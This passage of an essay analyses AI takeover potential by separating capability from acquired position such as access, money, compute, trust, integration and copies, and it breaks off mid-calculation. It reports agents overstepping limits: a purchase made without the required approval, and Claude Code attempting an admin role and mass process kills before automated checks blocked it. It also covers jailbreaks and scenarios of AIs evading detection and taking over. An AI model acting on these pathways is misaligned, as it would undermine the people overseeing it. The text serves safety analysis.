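# Capability and acquired position as separate components of an AI system's potential to take over

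## Capability, position and the point of no return

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or a group of systems, takes control of the world's major decisions away from people, who then cannot get it back. Whether a given system could carry one out depends on what it can do and on what it already has, such as money, computer access and people's trust. The two usually grow together, since businesses and governments give the most work to the systems that do it best. But either can grow without the other, and people would have to guard against them in different ways.

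Suppose one AI model beats every human expert at science, planning, programming and persuasion, but runs on a sealed computer with no network connection. A few vetted staff read its answers, and any of them can cut the power. Suppose a second, mediocre model runs payments, logistics and office work for thousands of organisations. A competent clerk would do most of its tasks better, but the model is cheap and runs all night, and most of the clerks have gone. If both systems turned out to have the wrong aims, the second could be harder to stop, even though it is less capable.

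There is a case for either answer. Cutting the power to the sealed machine takes a second, but someone has to decide to do it, and the only people the machine can communicate with are those who would decide. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it, according to the summary in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). A system trained inside a data centre is not necessarily confined there, so his view does not settle the question for the sealed machine. The mediocre system would not have to outwit anybody, because switching it off would halt wages and deliveries across thousands of organisations, and its customers would have their own reasons to keep it running.

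### The terms

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of the people it ought to serve. Depending on the context, these may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Misalignment does not require malice. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour, so nobody watching could have told which goal the agent had learned.

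Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, described the everyday picture of takeover in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), with AIs "firmly in political control of the world", ordering humans about and holding a monopoly on violence. Loss of control is a much wider term. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats being in control as the ability to set goals and achieve them. Under that definition, people can lose degrees of control to systems far below superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time. A retailer that no longer understands its own automated pricing has lost some control, but this isn't a takeover, and the retailer's government can still pass a law about it. A takeover is a loss of control at the highest level, where people decide what happens at all the others.

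Capability is what an AI system could do given suitable tools, access and resources, whether or not it has them now. Position is what the system holds in the world: access, resources, trust, integration into how organisations run, and running copies of itself. Either can exist without the other, as when a talented general is in prison and a king's less able nephew commands the palace guard. The sealed model is an isolated system, like the general, and the office model is an embedded one.

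Latent takeover potential is the chance that a system would succeed in taking control if it tried, whether or not it ever tries. For a deliberate takeover, the overall risk splits into two factors:

P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

A system's potential to take over is its chance of success if it tries, however unlikely it is to try. If a system has a 60% chance of success and one chance in a thousand of ever trying, the overall risk is 0.06%, which sounds tolerable, but the potential is 60%. If further training goes wrong and raises the chance of an attempt to one in ten, the risk rises a hundredfold to 6%, while the potential stays the same because the system's abilities and holdings haven't changed. The chance of an attempt could also rise because of a person, who, as Bengio and colleagues point out, could simply instruct an AI to undermine human control.

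The two factors are not independent. A system that pursues a goal sensibly has more reason to try when it is likely to win, so good behaviour from a weak system is little evidence of how a strong one would behave. The formula also leaves out takeovers that nobody attempts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active loss of control, where a system works against human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people delegate decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until oversight is no longer practical.

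An AI system could have the potential to take over without intending to. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional but detailed forecast, describes a company's safety team discovering that its newest model could probably hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it ever got out. The tests leave open "whether it would 'want' to do this". By 2029 in the scenario, everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity if they turned on it. They have not done so, and people trust them more with every quiet week. The takeover comes in the next chapter. The scenario is not evidence that events will go this way, but it illustrates how a system's position can grow fastest while it is behaving well.

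In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a related condition for society as a whole, which they call a state of vulnerability. In this state, AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough capability and access to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so they think the state would stay precarious even if someone solved alignment.

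### The date that matters

In his 2020 post, Kokotajlo mainly argues that the everyday picture of takeover leads people to plan around the wrong date. The post was prompted by thinking about careers. A plan that takes ten years to work is no use if the chance to change anything ends in five, even if AIs do not visibly run the world for another twenty. Kokotajlo therefore argues for forecasting the point of no return, after which people who want to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it by much. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about climate change, where the damage lags so far behind its causes that the time to act may end long before the harm occurs.

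He gave three examples. In one, a superhuman AI is still locked in its laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to finish their own versions, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Conquest might take years, but it would still be "already game over". In another, "various weak and narrow AIs" have spread through the economy. Their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe, and the AIs earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at persuasion but not yet at much else, and persuasion tools have left public debate so factional that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

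No AI has attacked anyone in any of these examples. The locked-up AI has almost no position, but people have run out of time to deal with its competitors. The economy example is the reverse, and the closest to the office system. No single AI in it has to be clever or have a plan, because the damage comes from money and dependence.

Kokotajlo's example also has the biggest gap in its argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that anyone who calls a loss irreversible must explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed. Kokotajlo says that there is too much political opposition to act, but he does not show that the opposition would last, and political majorities do change, sometimes after a single scandal. The example needs something that keeps the route closed, such as organisations that can no longer function without the systems, or systems that have become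 capable enough to defend their position.

There may also be no single moment of no return, because the point at which it is too late depends on who is trying to act and what they can do. A government that can shut down data centres has a later point of no return than a few researchers who can only publish warnings. Kokotajlo's definition partly reflects this, since it refers to what a particular "we" can still do, and he allows that influence might decline over several years or might already be declining. It seems best to treat the point of no return as a period of time, and to ask whose influence is declining and over what.

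*Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo's follow-up, argues that the point of no return could come even earlier. It could be the day someone deploys an advanced misaligned AI, the day its training finishes, or years before that, when weaker systems change the course of events for the worse. At first, an AI would only need to neutralise its opposition, not conquer anything, because delay would then work in its favour. Kokotajlo wrote that the opposition in 2020 consisted of a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" with blogs, and that the AI could just back up the many high-status people who would already be insisting that the safety methods worked.

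In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, far too much to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to persuade the government that a certain set of safeguards will be sufficient. The point of no return passes while economic growth looks normal. Kokotajlo compares this to European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans from captured ports and forts, yet world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He rightly warns against relying on the analogy. It shows that dominance can come before it appears in economic statistics, but it has no bearing on how likely an AI is to achieve dominance.

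The opposition has grown since then. Stix and colleagues record that by late 2025, a California law required developers to identify and report loss-of-control incidents, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI required them to assess and mitigate the risk of losing control. Persuading a few officials would no longer be enough, though a law's effectiveness depends on the people who enforce it.

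Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes an even earlier threshold in Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. It comes when the time left before AI escapes control is shorter than the time needed to learn how to control it. Russell says most of the people he talks to think it has already passed. This threshold is less final than Kokotajlo's, because if the companies slowed down, the time left would lengthen and the threshold could move back into the future.

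Kokotajlo still distinguishes the loss of control from the catastrophe that might follow. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he said that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably have lost control within a couple of years, with misaligned AIs "running the show", but he corrected the suggestion that he expects everyone to be dead by then. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with him in the same conversation, mainly about speed. Erdil put the chance of a runaway acceleration in AI research over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

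### Why not wait for an attack?

If Kokotajlo is even roughly right, a visible attack is a poor warning sign. It may come after the point of no return, or never come, because an AI that people can no longer remove has nothing to gain from attacking. Auditors can examine capability and position beforehand, although nobody can look up what goals a system will have next year. They can find out today which accounts the system can draw on, who would notice if it stopped, and how long replacing it would take.

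Tests of behaviour provide limited evidence. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". That label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, which are well behind current systems, and none scored highly for how well its findings would apply to real deployment. Those scores may never improve for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would run a realistic experiment on them.

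Smaller failures could give warning, and Kokotajlo counts such "warning shots" among the things that would make the transition to advanced AI slower in the sense he cares about. According to Gardels, one AI company's chief executive told Russell that governments will not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this is the best case. Relying on a disaster as a warning works only if it happens while people can still act on it.

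### From capability to access

For years the discussion was mostly about capability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to shape that discussion, Nick Bostrom asked what a machine far more intelligent than any human could do, and whether one project's lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. He treated access mainly as something such a machine would acquire. By 2024 researchers such as Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt were asking whether safety measures could contain a model even if it was misaligned, which makes the model's access a central question. In November 2025 Stix and colleagues went further with a framework that sets aside capabilities and propensities and examines where people deploy a system, its affordances (the opportunities its surroundings give it to affect the world) and its permissions. Three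 months later Bengio and colleagues listed the deployment environment as a separate factor alongside capability and propensity, so the same model poses a different risk when it has access to cloud computing than when it answers customers' questions.

Stix and colleagues chose to focus on access because researchers understand capabilities and propensities too poorly to build policy on them, whereas an organisation can cut a system's permissions immediately. They do not claim that capability matters less, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might manipulate its users into restoring its permissions.

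## How the two components are told apart

Suppose an AI system empties a company's bank account. It may have found a flaw in the bank's software that no human had noticed, or someone in the finance department may have given it the password. If it was given the password, the company can change the password. If it found a flaw, every bank should worry about every system that is as skilled, wherever it runs. Most real cases would involve both skill and access, and the right remedy depends on how much of each.

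### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to separate capability from acquired position. The paper, from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, recommends that auditors examine a system not only when someone trains a new model but also whenever anyone proposes giving a system new affordances, such as an internet connection, a robot arm or a person who reads its answers.

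They define three sets of capabilities. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances at all, including ones it has no way of getting. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from where it is. The sets nest:

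contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

Anything a system can do now, its contextual capabilities, is also reachable, and anything reachable is also an absolute capability. A new affordance can turn an absolute capability into a contextual one, but it can't add to the absolute capabilities, because they already include everything the system could do with any possible affordance.

A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection has an absolute capability to browse, but not a contextual one. A trained model that is stored on a disk and hasn't been loaded can't chat with anyone or do anything to get itself loaded, so chatting is an absolute capability for it but neither a contextual nor a reachable one. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capabilities with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It might have been unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with web access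 it could have found an online calculator.

The calculator example also shows that the boundary between contextual and reachable is vague. If GPT-4 already had web access, it was only a few steps from the answer, and whether it could add the numbers "right now" depends on how much time "right now" covers. This matters little for arithmetic but more for access to payments, because an auditor might record a system as having none even though it could get a company's payment credentials in an afternoon.

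Different kinds of capability can also grow at different times. In offline training, where a model learns from a fixed collection of text, the model can only output predictions for the current batch, so its contextual and reachable capabilities stay roughly constant, while its absolute capabilities may increase a great deal. When a company releases the model, its contextual and reachable capabilities jump because many people can now use it, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

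When people contrast capability with position, they mean something close to absolute capability. Affordances make up most of position, but perhaps not all of it. For example, customers' dependence on the office system makes the system harder to remove but doesn't help it perform any particular task.

### A pianist without a piano

Philosophers drew much the same distinction decades earlier, usually while arguing about free will or political power. A concert pianist on a train can play the piano in the sense that she has the ability, but she can't play there because the train has no piano. A beginner sitting at a piano has the chance to play but lacks the ability. J. L. Austin distinguished three things that people mean by "can", as Kittle recounts in *On General and Non-General Abilities* (2022): that someone has the ability, the chance, or both.

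Later writers gave the distinction their own names. Alfred Mele contrasts general and specific ability. He wrote that he was able to golf, but not just then, because his office was too small for a golf course. Peter Morriss, a political theorist, says that the pianist on the train has the ability to play but lacks the "ableness", which also requires the right circumstances. Kadri Vihvelin contrasts narrow and wide ability. A narrow ability is "what it takes" to do something, meaning the skill plus a mind and body in a condition to use it. A wide ability also requires the means and the opportunity, with nothing external in the way. In *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, Clarke says a guitarist can lack the wide ability to play because there is no guitar nearby, the only guitar is in a locked closet, or a "guitar bully" will tackle anyone who reaches for it. Many of the safeguards that companies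 put around AI models work like the bully, because the model has the skill and the means but a filter blocks the attempt.

These pairs give the same result for the train but not for every case. Vihvelin holds that a pianist who is unconscious during surgery keeps her general ability, since she hasn't forgotten how to play, but has no narrow ability until she wakes up. A model in cold storage is in a similar condition.

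| Person | General ability | Narrow ability | Wide or specific ability | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pianist at a piano | Yes | Yes | Yes | A running model with the tools it needs |
| Pianist on a train | Yes | Yes | No | A running model that can browse but has no connection |
| Unconscious pianist beside a piano | Yes | No | No | A model in cold storage |
| Beginner at a piano | No | No | No | A weak model with plenty of access |

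Absolute capability corresponds to general ability (and roughly to Morriss's "ability"), and contextual capability corresponds to wide or specific ability (and to Morriss's "ableness"). Reachable capability has no direct counterpart among these terms, but Mele's definition of specific ability, as quoted in Whittle's *Dispositional Abilities* (2010), can accommodate it because it covers doing something now or at a specified later time. For example, a pianist who will be home by eight has the specific ability to play at eight. Sharkey and colleagues also include the case of a pianist who has no piano at home but persuades a neighbour to lend one.

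Vihvelin also holds that two people who are exact internal duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same narrow abilities. Unlike people, AI models can have exact duplicates. If someone copies a model onto two identical machines, connects one to a bank and leaves the other unconnected, any difference in what the copies can do comes from their surroundings.

*Ableness and ability* (Dowding, 1990) discusses a case that fits the distinction badly, that of a committee member whose vote happens to decide the outcome. Brian Barry had argued that such a voter has ableness but not ability. Keith Dowding, a political scientist, argued that she has neither, because she has one vote like everybody else, and it is decisive only because of how the other members' preferences line up. He would say that she has a resource that she can use powerfully under certain conditions.

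Morriss had called it a fallacy to reduce power to resources. In *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), Dowding replied that it isn't one if people measure resources relative to what others have. The power that a sum of money gives its owner, for example, depends on how money is distributed. This seems right for AI systems too. A system with a tenth of the world's computing power is in a strong position if nobody else has more than a hundredth, but in a much weaker one if an opponent has half.

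### Are capability and affordances independent?

Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and affordances as orthogonal, meaning that either can increase while the other stays the same. Their definitions guarantee this independence, because absolute capability already allows for every possible affordance, so no actual affordance can add to it. An increase in either calls for more auditing.

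This definition of absolute capability is too generous because it counts any affordance. A trivial program that forwards questions to a better model would be absolutely capable of answering whatever that model can answer. GPT-4 would have been absolutely capable of six-digit addition, however bad it was at arithmetic, because calculators exist. The sensible restriction is to count a system's skill at using a tool as its own capability, but not the work the tool does. GPT-4's capability would then be finding a calculator and entering the right numbers.

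A related question is which object has the capability. Whittle discusses a pile of uranium fitted with boron rods, which drop into place to absorb radiation if it reaches a critical level. The uranium is disposed to chain-react, but the combination of uranium and lowered rods isn't. Whittle thinks it matters little which object we describe, because a claim about one can be translated into a claim about the other. The choice matters a good deal for AI because the parts can be separated. A company might truthfully report that its model and filters together won't produce instructions for a weapon, but someone could steal the model without the filters.

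Prompts are harder to classify because they come from outside the model but change what it can do. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that can't carry out cyberattacks until someone puts documentation for attack software into its prompt. They treat the prompt as part of the system, so the model with the documentation is a different system with different absolute capabilities, even though its weights, the numbers it learned in training, haven't changed. This preserves the definition only for a system that doesn't change. A model with internet access could find and read the documentation itself, in which case an affordance would have raised its capability. Capability and affordances are therefore independent at any given moment but can affect each other over time.

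Other prompts add no information and only bring out an ability the model already has. Kittle imagines Marvin, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one song, and Margot, who can do it to any music. Neither can do it in silence. Kittle says both have a general ability even when no music is playing, but Marvin's works in a narrower range of circumstances. A model that solves a problem only when the user words it in one peculiar way is like Marvin. It has the capability, but an evaluator who never finds the wording will miss it. This is one reason, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, tests of behaviour can prove that a system is able to do something but can't conclusively prove that it isn't.

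Tools often change both components at once. A browser plugin consists of an interface, which is an affordance, and instructions for using it, which change the system's capability.

**Computing power** causes a different problem, because many current models do better on hard problems when they can generate more reasoning before they answer. It would be odd to attribute the improvement entirely to position, since the model does the reasoning, or entirely to capability, since the improvement disappears without the extra computing. It is probably best to treat capability as a curve showing how a model's performance changes with its computing budget, and to treat the budget itself as part of the model's position. Suppose one model solves 40% of a set of problems with a minute of computing on each and 70% with an hour, while another solves 50% either way. The second model is more capable with a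 minute and the first with an hour, so any comparison of the two has to specify a budget.

Spending computing power on further training, by contrast, changes the model and therefore the whole curve. It can also take little computation. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method that drastically improved a language model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of the computation used in its original training.

**Skill at gaining access** is a capability that a system can use to acquire position. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only link to the outside is a terminal for talking to researchers. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. Its contextual capabilities would be small, but its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large. A much less capable system could reach almost nothing from the same terminal.

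This suggests that measuring affordances requires knowing something about the system that has them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), the psychologist J. J. Gibson coined the word and used it for such things as the edibility of an apple or the walkability of a trail. A terminal is a route to the internet only for a system that can persuade people, just as a trail is walkable only for creatures that can walk.

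Sharkey and colleagues expect capability and affordances to become correlated at high levels of capability. Thieves have more reason to steal a highly capable model, and such a model is more likely to be able to copy itself out of the company's computers. This is compatible with orthogonality, just as height and weight are separate measurements even though tall people tend to be heavier. But the correlation makes the combination of very high capability and very little access less stable than it appears on the graph.

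### Options and motives

A system can have both capability and position without wanting to use them against anyone. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates an AI's options from its motivations. Capability and position together determine which options the AI has and how likely each one is to work, while motivations determine how the AI evaluates those options.

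Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She would get about $10 million and have to go on the run, and she puts her chance of getting away with it at about 50%. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears failure, and how happy she is in her job. In a simplified form, with p as her chance of success, she steals if:

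p × (value of the money − dislike of lying and stealing) − (1 − p) × cost of failure > value of carrying on as normal

Made-up numbers show how the parts interact, though Carlsmith gives none. Suppose the employee values the money at 100, the lying and stealing at −20, failure at −150, and carrying on as normal at 10. At a 50% chance of success, stealing comes to 40 − 75 = −35, so she stays honest. If the company promotes her to run the payment system and her chance of success rises to 95%, stealing comes to 76 − 7.5 = 68.5, and she takes the money. Her motives and skills haven't changed. If she had instead stayed in her old job and taken a very good hacking course, the increase in capability could have had the same effect.

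Carlsmith describes two kinds of protection against AI takeover, option control and motivation control. Societies use option control against crime when they make it difficult, and motivation control when they teach children that it is wrong. Taking away an AI system's access is option control, and locking the system in a box is an extreme version. But Carlsmith points out that people who want to use the system have to give it some options to affect the world, so a useful system is never perfectly isolated.

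Motives also make capability harder to measure. Carlsmith distinguishes developing a capability, which makes an AI able to do a task if it tries, from eliciting it, which means getting the AI to try its hardest. A model might score badly because it can't do the task or because it didn't try. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, GPT-3.5 usually refused to produce harmful content, but users showed that it could by getting around the refusals with specially designed prompts, known as jailbreaks. The refusals reflected a propensity, or behavioral tendency, rather than a lack of capability.

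The definition of latent takeover potential also includes the condition "if it tried", which philosophers have found problematic. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conditional analysis, someone has an ability if they would succeed if they tried. Whittle repeats a standard objection: perhaps a comatose patient would walk if he chose to, but he can't choose anything, so an ability of that sort is worth little. Similarly, Carlsmith notes that an AI's search for plans might never include one for seizing power, even one it would have liked. Such a system still seems to have high potential if it would succeed by trying, because a user could suggest the plan to it, which isn't possible with a comatose patient.

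### The sealed-machine test

Any feature of an AI system can be sorted by copying the system onto a sealed machine, with no network connection and nobody at the keyboard, and checking whether the feature is still there. If it is, it belongs to the system; otherwise, it was part of the system's position. The copy should include every file that makes up the system, such as its weights, standing prompts, stored notes and any database it searches. The machine should have the same amount of computing power for every system being compared.

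Knowledge of chemistry passes the test, and so does skill at persuasion, even though there is nobody on the sealed machine to persuade. The system no longer has its customers' trust, its bank balance or its other running copies. The isolated system described earlier loses almost nothing, while the office system loses nearly everything that made it hard to stop.

Some features are partly capability and partly acquired position. When a system moves to a new setting, a password in its notes moves with it, but access to the bank account doesn't, because that depends on the bank continuing to accept the password. Similarly, a downloaded encyclopedia counts as part of the system, but a subscription to a search engine doesn't. How well the system performs with a given amount of computing power also stays the same, but it loses the computing power it had available.

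The test is to imagine copying the system to a sealed machine and see which features move with it. This identifies where a feature belongs, but it doesn't measure how large the feature is. Evaluators would have to build an imitation bank to find out whether the copy could run a bank's payments. The test also doesn't separate capability from motives, since a tendency to refuse harmful requests would move with the copy too. Evaluators still have to ask whether each feature that moves reflects what the system can do or what it is inclined to do.

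Access that a system gained through its own skill needs particular care, because the system keeps the skill when it loses the access. Suppose two systems have the same administrator's account, one because a manager assigned it and the other because it talked a manager into it. Both lose the account on the sealed machine. Cancelling the account would deal with the first system's access, but the second might talk someone into giving it another.

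## What an AI system's position consists of

If an AI system moved to a sealed machine, it would leave behind five kinds of position: access and permissions, money and computing power, trust and delegated authority, integration, and copies of itself.

### Two published lists

Stix and colleagues use a shorter list, which they recommend to policymakers as a way of reducing the risk of losing control. It has three parts:

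- **Deployment context** is what people use a system for and where. A system that transliterates old documents for an army and one that helps it choose targets are both in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context.
- **Affordances** include such things as an email account or the ability to create cloud accounts.
- **Permissions** are what the system has authorisation to do with its affordances. A model might have access to a social media site, with permission to read posts but not to publish them. It might also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, and then the permission is useless until it gets one.

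Bengio and colleagues list criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of whatever the AI system interacts with, such as an energy grid or a cloud platform. Access covers the system's resources and channels, including internet connections and personal conversations with users. Permissions are the actions the system is authorised to take, such as running code, making payments or opening accounts. The two lists are very similar, but they don't independently confirm each other, because Charlotte Stix also belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*.

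| Kind of position | Stix and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Affordances | Access |
| Permissions | Permissions | Permissions |
| Money and computing power | Partly, under affordances | Partly, under access and permissions |
| Integration | Partly, under deployment context | Partly, under criticality |
| Trust | Only as a way to gain more permissions | Not listed |
| Copies | Not listed | Only as something that access makes possible |

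Trust and copies are probably missing because both lists are meant for people deciding about a particular deployment. A manager can set a system's permissions, but not how carefully the staff will read its output in six months. The manager also sees only one deployment. A thousand companies could each sensibly let the same model pay their small bills, and none would have any reason to notice that it was doing so for all of them.

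### Access and permissions

Access determines which actions a system can take at all. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools that connect other software to AI agents, which are AI systems that can act through tools as well as answer questions. Some tools only let an agent read or analyse information, while others let it change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that change things rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and general-purpose tools, such as web browsers, rose from 41% to 50%. Downloads are a rough measure because they don't show how often agents use a tool, and the data leave out private tools. General-purpose tools also make access harder to audit, because a browser is a single entry on a list of tools but lets an agent do almost anything that people do online.

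*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, which helped them go wherever a human visitor could. The index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches. Browser agents worked at levels 4 and 5, although some asked for approval before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once a company had set them up, and an incoming email alone could start them.

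Some rules restrict an AI system only if it follows them. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it bought the item even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying anything. Latent takeover potential concerns what would happen if a system tried to take over, so its position should include every action that would succeed, whether or not that action is allowed. Auditors could measure this by attempting forbidden actions from the system's own account, in a safe copy of its environment, and recording which ones work.

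The ability to grant access is especially important because a system could use it to get other kinds of access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which someone asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

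### Money and computing power

An AI system's position includes money it can spend, even if it doesn't own that money. A sensible measure is the largest sum the system could move before anyone stopped it, which can be far more than its official limit. Suppose a purchasing agent can pay up to $500 at a time without approval, make 200 payments a day, and has its accounts checked once a week. It could spend $500 × 200 × 7 = $700,000 between checks.

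The number of public software packages that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, by Stein's count. The amounts that agents spend for themselves still seem small. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied x402, the most widely deployed payment protocol for AI agents. They found 137 million payments on one blockchain over 280 days to June 2026, worth $44 million in total, or about 32 cents each. But 85% of the payments were either fictitious or stayed within a linked group of wallets, and they estimated that independent spending was between $188,000 and $20 million. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 20,922 registered agent identities that offered tools, but only 445 active wallets linked to them.

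These figures miss most of the money that agents could direct. An agent that manages a large retailer's advertising might control more money than all of those wallets combined, but the accounts would show its spending as the retailer's. Having a wallet also doesn't make an agent independent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet lets an agent trade without human approval, but administrators can still shut down the servers it runs on.

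Computing power lets a system think for longer, run more copies of itself and train new models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The central estimates are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from other companies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading labs together use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

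These figures all describe companies, whereas a model's own share is the computing power it can direct. Nobody has publicly measured that share, but another incident at Anthropic gives some idea of its size. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of chips during training jobs. The automated check caught this too. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude was seeking power, but a single session came close to stopping a substantial amount of AI training.

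### Trust and delegated authority

Here, trusting a system means acting on its output or letting it act without checking. Trust is separate from permission. Two programmers might both require an agent to ask before every command, but if only one reads the commands, the other's agent can do more.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. They rejected 39% of its plans, so they were reading at least some of what they approved. For a controlled test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also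 making a case for its automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. But the decline over a session fits the findings of *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, that how closely people monitor an agent depends partly on trust, time and fatigue.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about a million actions that customers' agents took through its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the actions with a limited view of the customers' systems. Even if the 73% is accurate, human involvement is a weak safeguard when people catch only one dangerous command in seven.

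The same study contains some evidence that trust can grow without a change in capability. New users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't simply stopped supervising it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. If better models were the only cause, the length should have jumped whenever Anthropic released one, but it rose smoothly. Anthropic suggests that growing trust was one of several causes, along with more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

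In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The check is an AI system with few tools of its own, but it has authority over what other systems may do. An auditor who examined only the coding agents would miss that authority.

Delegated authority can also bind people who don't particularly trust the AI. When a company's purchasing agent places an order, the supplier ships the goods because the order counts as the company's.

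For the general public, the available numbers mostly measure how many people a system reaches. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), and was handling about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. One product could therefore give false information to a great many people, but these figures don't show how many would believe it or act on it. Researchers could measure this better by planting errors in a system's answers, as in the coding experiment, with suitable safeguards, and counting how many people notice.

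### Integration

Integration is how much other people's work depends on a system. A highly integrated system is hard to remove and could do damage just by stopping. An organisation could measure integration by switching the system off for a day and recording what fails and how long the staff take to do the work by hand.

Usage figures show that integration is uneven, though they are a poor substitute for such a test. In the United States, reported AI use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, according to Bengio and colleagues. About two thirds of the tools that Stein examined were for software and other IT work, and these tools accounted for about 90% of downloads.

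Many products may depend on the same few models. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so an outage or a flaw in one model could affect many products. But nine of the 30 let customers choose between models from different companies. A business that can easily switch from Claude to GPT depends more on the agent platform than on either model.

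Much less public information exists about government and critical infrastructure, where integration could matter most. Stein found public tools for tax filing, managing medication and navigating drones, but relatively few official tools for high-stakes work outside finance. This count is a lower bound, because an army or a power company would have little reason to publish its tools. Some financial regulators have begun to monitor how much critical institutions depend on a few language models. Other regulators could do the same for hospitals and electricity grids.

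### Copies

A model's copies include its running instances and the stored weights from which someone could start more. Running copies let a system do many things at once, and stopping one leaves the others running. Stored weights do nothing by themselves, but they make it possible to restart a system after every running copy is shut down.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* offers a way to estimate the amount of work that running copies can do. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's models were producing roughly 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). Epoch AI converted this into human workers in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which gives:

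19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

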